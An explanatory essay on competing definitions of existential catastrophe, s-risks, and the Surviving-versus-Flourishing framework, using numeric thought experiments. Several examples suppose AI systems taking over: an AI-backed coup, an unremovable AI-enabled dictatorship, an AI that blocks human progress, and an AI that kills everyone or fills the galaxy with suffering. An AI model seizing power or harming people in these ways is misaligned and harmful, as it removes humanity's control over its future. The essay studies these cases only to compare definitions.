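The difference between expected value and potential shows up most clearly when people are lucky. Suppose humanity has a 60 percent chance of a flourishing future, worth 100, and will otherwise have a future worth nothing. The owners of a powerful AI then stage a coup, which cuts the chance to 6 percent. The expected value before and after the coup is

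0.60 × 100 = 60 and 0.06 × 100 = 6.

The coup has destroyed 54 of the 60, or 90 percent. But it eventually fails by sheer luck, and the future flourishes.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the coup as an existential catastrophe and its failure as a eucatastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 wording, the coup was not an existential catastrophe because the loss wasn't permanent. It arguably wasn't one under Ord's 2020 definition either, since good futures remained possible throughout. But Ord included cases with "some remote chance of recovery" and left the thresholds vague, so a 6 percent chance could arguably count as remote.

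Anyone deciding whether to prevent the coup can ignore this disagreement, because the coup raises the chance of losing the good future from 40 to 94 percent whether or not it counts as an existential catastrophe. The definition matters more to people who make or check forecasts. Without a shared definition, they could not agree afterwards on who had correctly predicted whether an existential catastrophe would happen this century.

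The result also depends on what the other future is worth. If it is worth 20 instead of nothing, the expected value falls from 68 to 24.8, a loss of about 64 percent. Greaves thought 90 percent was a possible threshold for "a large fraction" and 50 percent was also reasonable, so this coup would be a catastrophe only under the 50 percent threshold.

Measuring a loss against what is left has some strange effects. An event that later cuts the 6 percent chance to zero destroys all the remaining value, so it is an existential catastrophe, although it lowers the chance by only 6 points. A fall from 60 to 40 percent is a loss of 20 points but would probably not qualify. A gradual decline might not qualify at any stage. If 22 separate events each remove a tenth of the remaining value, the chance falls from 60 percent to about 5.9, slightly worse than after the coup, yet none of the events is an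 existential catastrophe. Calling the decline a catastrophe requires treating the whole series as one event, which is natural enough for a whimper but leaves it unclear when the event began.

### Whose probabilities, and when

Greaves asked which probabilities the calculation should use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had said they meant objective ones. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens had a probability of 1 all along, so no event can change the expected value of anything. We could instead use the chances in everyday descriptions of the world, where a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics is deterministic. It is then hard to say which level of description to use, however, since biology, psychology and the social sciences might all give different chances.

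Greaves preferred evidential probabilities, those that the available evidence supports. This is close to Bostrom's 2002 definition of a risk's probability as the best current estimate. But a definition can't rely on evidence alone, because an event can be disastrous without anyone having evidence of it, for example if an asteroid kills everybody and no one is left to revise an estimate.

Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that takes over the world and, thanks to advanced AI, can never fall. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping. If people later discover the truth, their estimate of how good the future will be drops sharply. Greaves thought it better to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it.

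To get this result, she used decision theory's distinction between evidence of a bad outcome and a cause of one. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that the dictatorship is permanent, and that the future is worth nothing if it is and 100 if it isn't. The expected value of the future is then 80.

- *Conditioning* on the discovery means supposing that people have learned the truth. The chance that the dictatorship is permanent rises to nearly 100 percent and the expected value falls to nearly zero, so the discovery is a catastrophe.
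- *Imaging* on the discovery means asking what it would cause. Finding a document doesn't make a regime any more durable, so the chance stays at 20 percent, the expected value stays at 80, and the discovery is no catastrophe.

Greaves chose imaging. She admitted that the definition has trouble with catastrophes everyone already knows about, because supposing that a known event occurs changes nothing. She suggested using the probabilities from just before the event.

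A simpler option would be to define existential catastrophe by the value the world actually loses. Greaves thought this reasonable but noted some strange results. Helping somebody across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it slightly changed who was born later and so led by chance to a permanent tyranny a century afterwards. This would be true even though nobody could have known it, and not helping might have been just as disastrous.

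Her own definition, in the paper that Greaves published in *The Monist* in 2024, counts only events that permanently destroy a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measured the fraction against immediate, painless extinction. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > *α* × [E(before) − E(extinction)],

where E is expected value and *α* is the chosen threshold. If extinction is worth 0 and the expected value falls from 60 to −60, the loss is 200 percent. The formula can therefore register that some futures are worse than extinction, which the 2002 categories could not do when they put the world of a cruel upload among the shrieks.

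The formula fails for anyone who expects the future to be worse than extinction. If E(before) is −10 and the threshold is 50 percent, the right-hand side is −5. An event that improves the expected value to −6 gives −4 on the left, which is greater than −5, so the improvement is an existential catastrophe under the formula. Greaves said that she was assuming extinction would be enormously bad and that people who disagree need a different benchmark.

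She also argued that potential, properly understood, is the same as expected value, and tested two other readings that Ord had discussed in a note. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of falling has destroyed none of it, because the best future is still possible. If potential is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible, permanent dictatorships don't count as existential catastrophes, because they are cases where humanity acts badly.

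### Risks of astronomical suffering

The word "permanent" in Greaves's definition rules out a hypothetical case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but the long-term future is unharmed. Greaves thought it might be better to exclude such cases, because nothing like them is a realistic concern, and to focus on events that make the whole future worse.

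Other writers classify futures by how much suffering they contain. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives two definitions of risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks. The older one, from 2017, covers outcomes with suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The newer one covers suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant compared with the suffering we should expect in the future.

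Lukas Gloor explained the change in a comment on that essay. Under the older definition, a galaxy-wide utopia where people still have occasional headaches could be an s-risk, which made it sound as though somebody ought to prevent it. Bostrom's 2003 estimate of 10³⁸ minds in a supercluster supports his point, since one headache each would probably add up to more pain than there has been in Earth's history.

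S-risks can fall into any of Bostrom's four 2002 categories. An AI that kills everyone, which Bostrom listed as a bang, might then run vast numbers of simulations containing beings that suffer. A regime that nobody can overthrow might keep billions of people in slavery-like conditions for generations without ever reaching posthumanity. That would be a crunch, though misery on a single planet might not count as cosmic. The cruel upload is a shriek. The evolutionary whimper would be an s-risk if the minds that won the competition were miserable rather than merely dull.

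Some s-risks fall into none of the categories. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works mainly on s-risks, gave the example of a universe one-quarter full of suffering and three-quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might consider humanity's potential fulfilled, and so see no existential catastrophe. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused ethics might call any future that doesn't almost completely abolish suffering an existential catastrophe.

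Most existential catastrophes would not involve suffering on an astronomical scale. An asteroid that killed all intelligent life, for example, would probably reduce total suffering. S-risks therefore only partly overlap with existential risks, though people sometimes mistakenly treat them as a subset.

### Four AI futures under each definition

The table applies the definitions to four permanent outcomes. In the first, the machines never create anything that has feelings. In the second, the upload takes power without killing anyone. Several entries are inferences, since the original texts do not discuss these exact cases.

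| Outcome | 2002 category | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord (2020) | Torres (2015) | Greaves | S-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines without consciousness replace humans | Bang or whimper | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they kill people | Yes | No |
| One upload rules a small, happy world | Shriek | If size matters | If size matters | No | If size matters | No |
| Humans live well under an AI that blocks further progress | Crunch | Depends on our chances without it | Yes, if we could have done far better | No | Depends on our chances without it | No |
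| An AI fills the galaxy with suffering | Any, or none | If it outweighs the good | If it outweighs the good | If we care about the victims | If it outweighs the good | Yes |

The definitions agree most about the case in which unconscious machines replace humanity, though for different reasons. Bostrom's category for the case depends on whether the replacement is sudden, but none of the later definitions depends on this. Torres's definition requires a terminal harm to somebody, which is hard to find if the last humans happily choose to have no children and die of old age. Greaves allowed that unconscious machines might create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe.

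People will judge the upload's world differently depending on how they value size. Suppose the future had an expected value of 60. If value is proportional to the number of happy lives, a small world is worth almost nothing, and nearly all of the 60 is lost. If a few billion happy people achieve most of what is worth achieving, the small world might be worth 45. That is a loss of 25 percent, too little to be an existential catastrophe under any reasonable threshold. Under Torres's definition, this world is not an existential catastrophe on either view, because lost potential doesn't count and nobody in it is dead or worse off.

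The AI that blocks progress is the case where expected value and potential lead to different conclusions. Suppose that without the AI, humanity has a 5 percent chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise go extinct, so the expected value is 5. The AI guarantees a pleasant, static life worth 10. Its arrival doubles the expected value, so it is a eucatastrophe by the expected-value definition. But it is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, because humanity permanently loses the chance of a future worth 100 and is left with one worth 10.

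Greaves's claim that potential is best understood as expected value would remove this disagreement, but a supporter of Ord's wording might want to keep it, since we can be glad that the AI saved us and still regret what we lost. But a definition that implies people should sometimes hope for an existential catastrophe is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent all of them. Expected value is a better guide to what to do, though it requires estimating the probability of extinction, which nobody can do with much confidence.

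Only the s-risk definition clearly covers a galaxy full of suffering, because it doesn't require comparing the suffering with whatever good exists alongside it. If the suffering were enormous but brief, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition would still cover it, but Greaves's would not, and neither would Ord's if a good future remained possible afterwards.

### Surviving and flourishing

Of the four definitions, all but Torres's treat a permanently mediocre future as a possible existential catastrophe. In 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought separated the two ideas. They defined "Surviving" as the probability that we avoid an existential catastrophe this century, meaning a future of nearly zero value, and "Flourishing" as the expected value of the future if we do survive.

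The definitions differ on a future locked in at a tenth of the best achievable value. Ord could well call it a dystopia, since most of our potential would be lost. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's terms, we would have survived, because a tenth is well above zero, but we would be flourishing poorly.

Convergence Analysis also distinguished an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. The definition based on potential leaves out such a future because humanity never loses the ability to do better. Much of the possible value is still never realized, though no one could name a date when the disaster happened.

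MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argued that work on Flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on Surviving. He thought it concerned a larger problem, which fewer people work on, but that progress was probably harder. The argument about size rests on a multiplication. Suppose we have a 90 percent chance of surviving, and that futures in which we survive achieve 20 percent of the best possible value on average. The expected value is then

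0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

With a 90 percent chance of surviving and an average achievement of 20 percent, the expected value is 0.18. Removing all the remaining risk would raise it to 0.20. Raising the average achievement to about 22 percent would do as much, and raising it to 40 percent would do nine times as much. These figures are illustrative, and different ones can reverse the argument. With a 50 percent chance of surviving and an average achievement of 90 percent, reducing the risk could add far more than raising achievement.

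The conclusion therefore depends on whether surviving futures are likely to be much worse than the best ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that they are, because a great future is a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that a narrow target does not by itself make a great future very unlikely, because people may be aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for the few shapes that work.

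The comparison with aircraft supports a weaker claim than it may seem. Engineers can see when a plane crashes and change the design, but people who have settled on the wrong values may be satisfied with the result, as they would be in Ord's desired dystopias.

MacAskill thought the strongest argument against his view was the difficulty of making progress, according to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*. A government can stockpile vaccines to lower the risk of an engineered plague, but it is much less obvious what to do now to make a civilization better a thousand years later. MacAskill recommended working towards what he called viatopia, a temporary state from which society could guide itself to something close to the best future, rather than aiming for one narrow picture of the ideal. Viatopia resembles the state of greater wisdom and open options that Bostrom wanted in 2013,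 and it has the same problem that people must agree on who does the guiding.

Another worry is that the fractions can make a good future sound bad. Tremlett (2026) organized a week of discussion of the essays, announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, and one contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* noted a "missing mood" in the series. A future scored at a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one sounds barren, yet our own world with all its harm and pain removed might score no better, and most people would be delighted to live there.

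This objection to the tone is fair, and it may apply to more than the tone. A scale with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 puts a painless version of our world almost exactly at 0. It implies that a happy world of billions is hardly better than an empty one, which is the conclusion Cremer and Kemp found so strange. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to doubt the scale, or at least the assumption that value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use.
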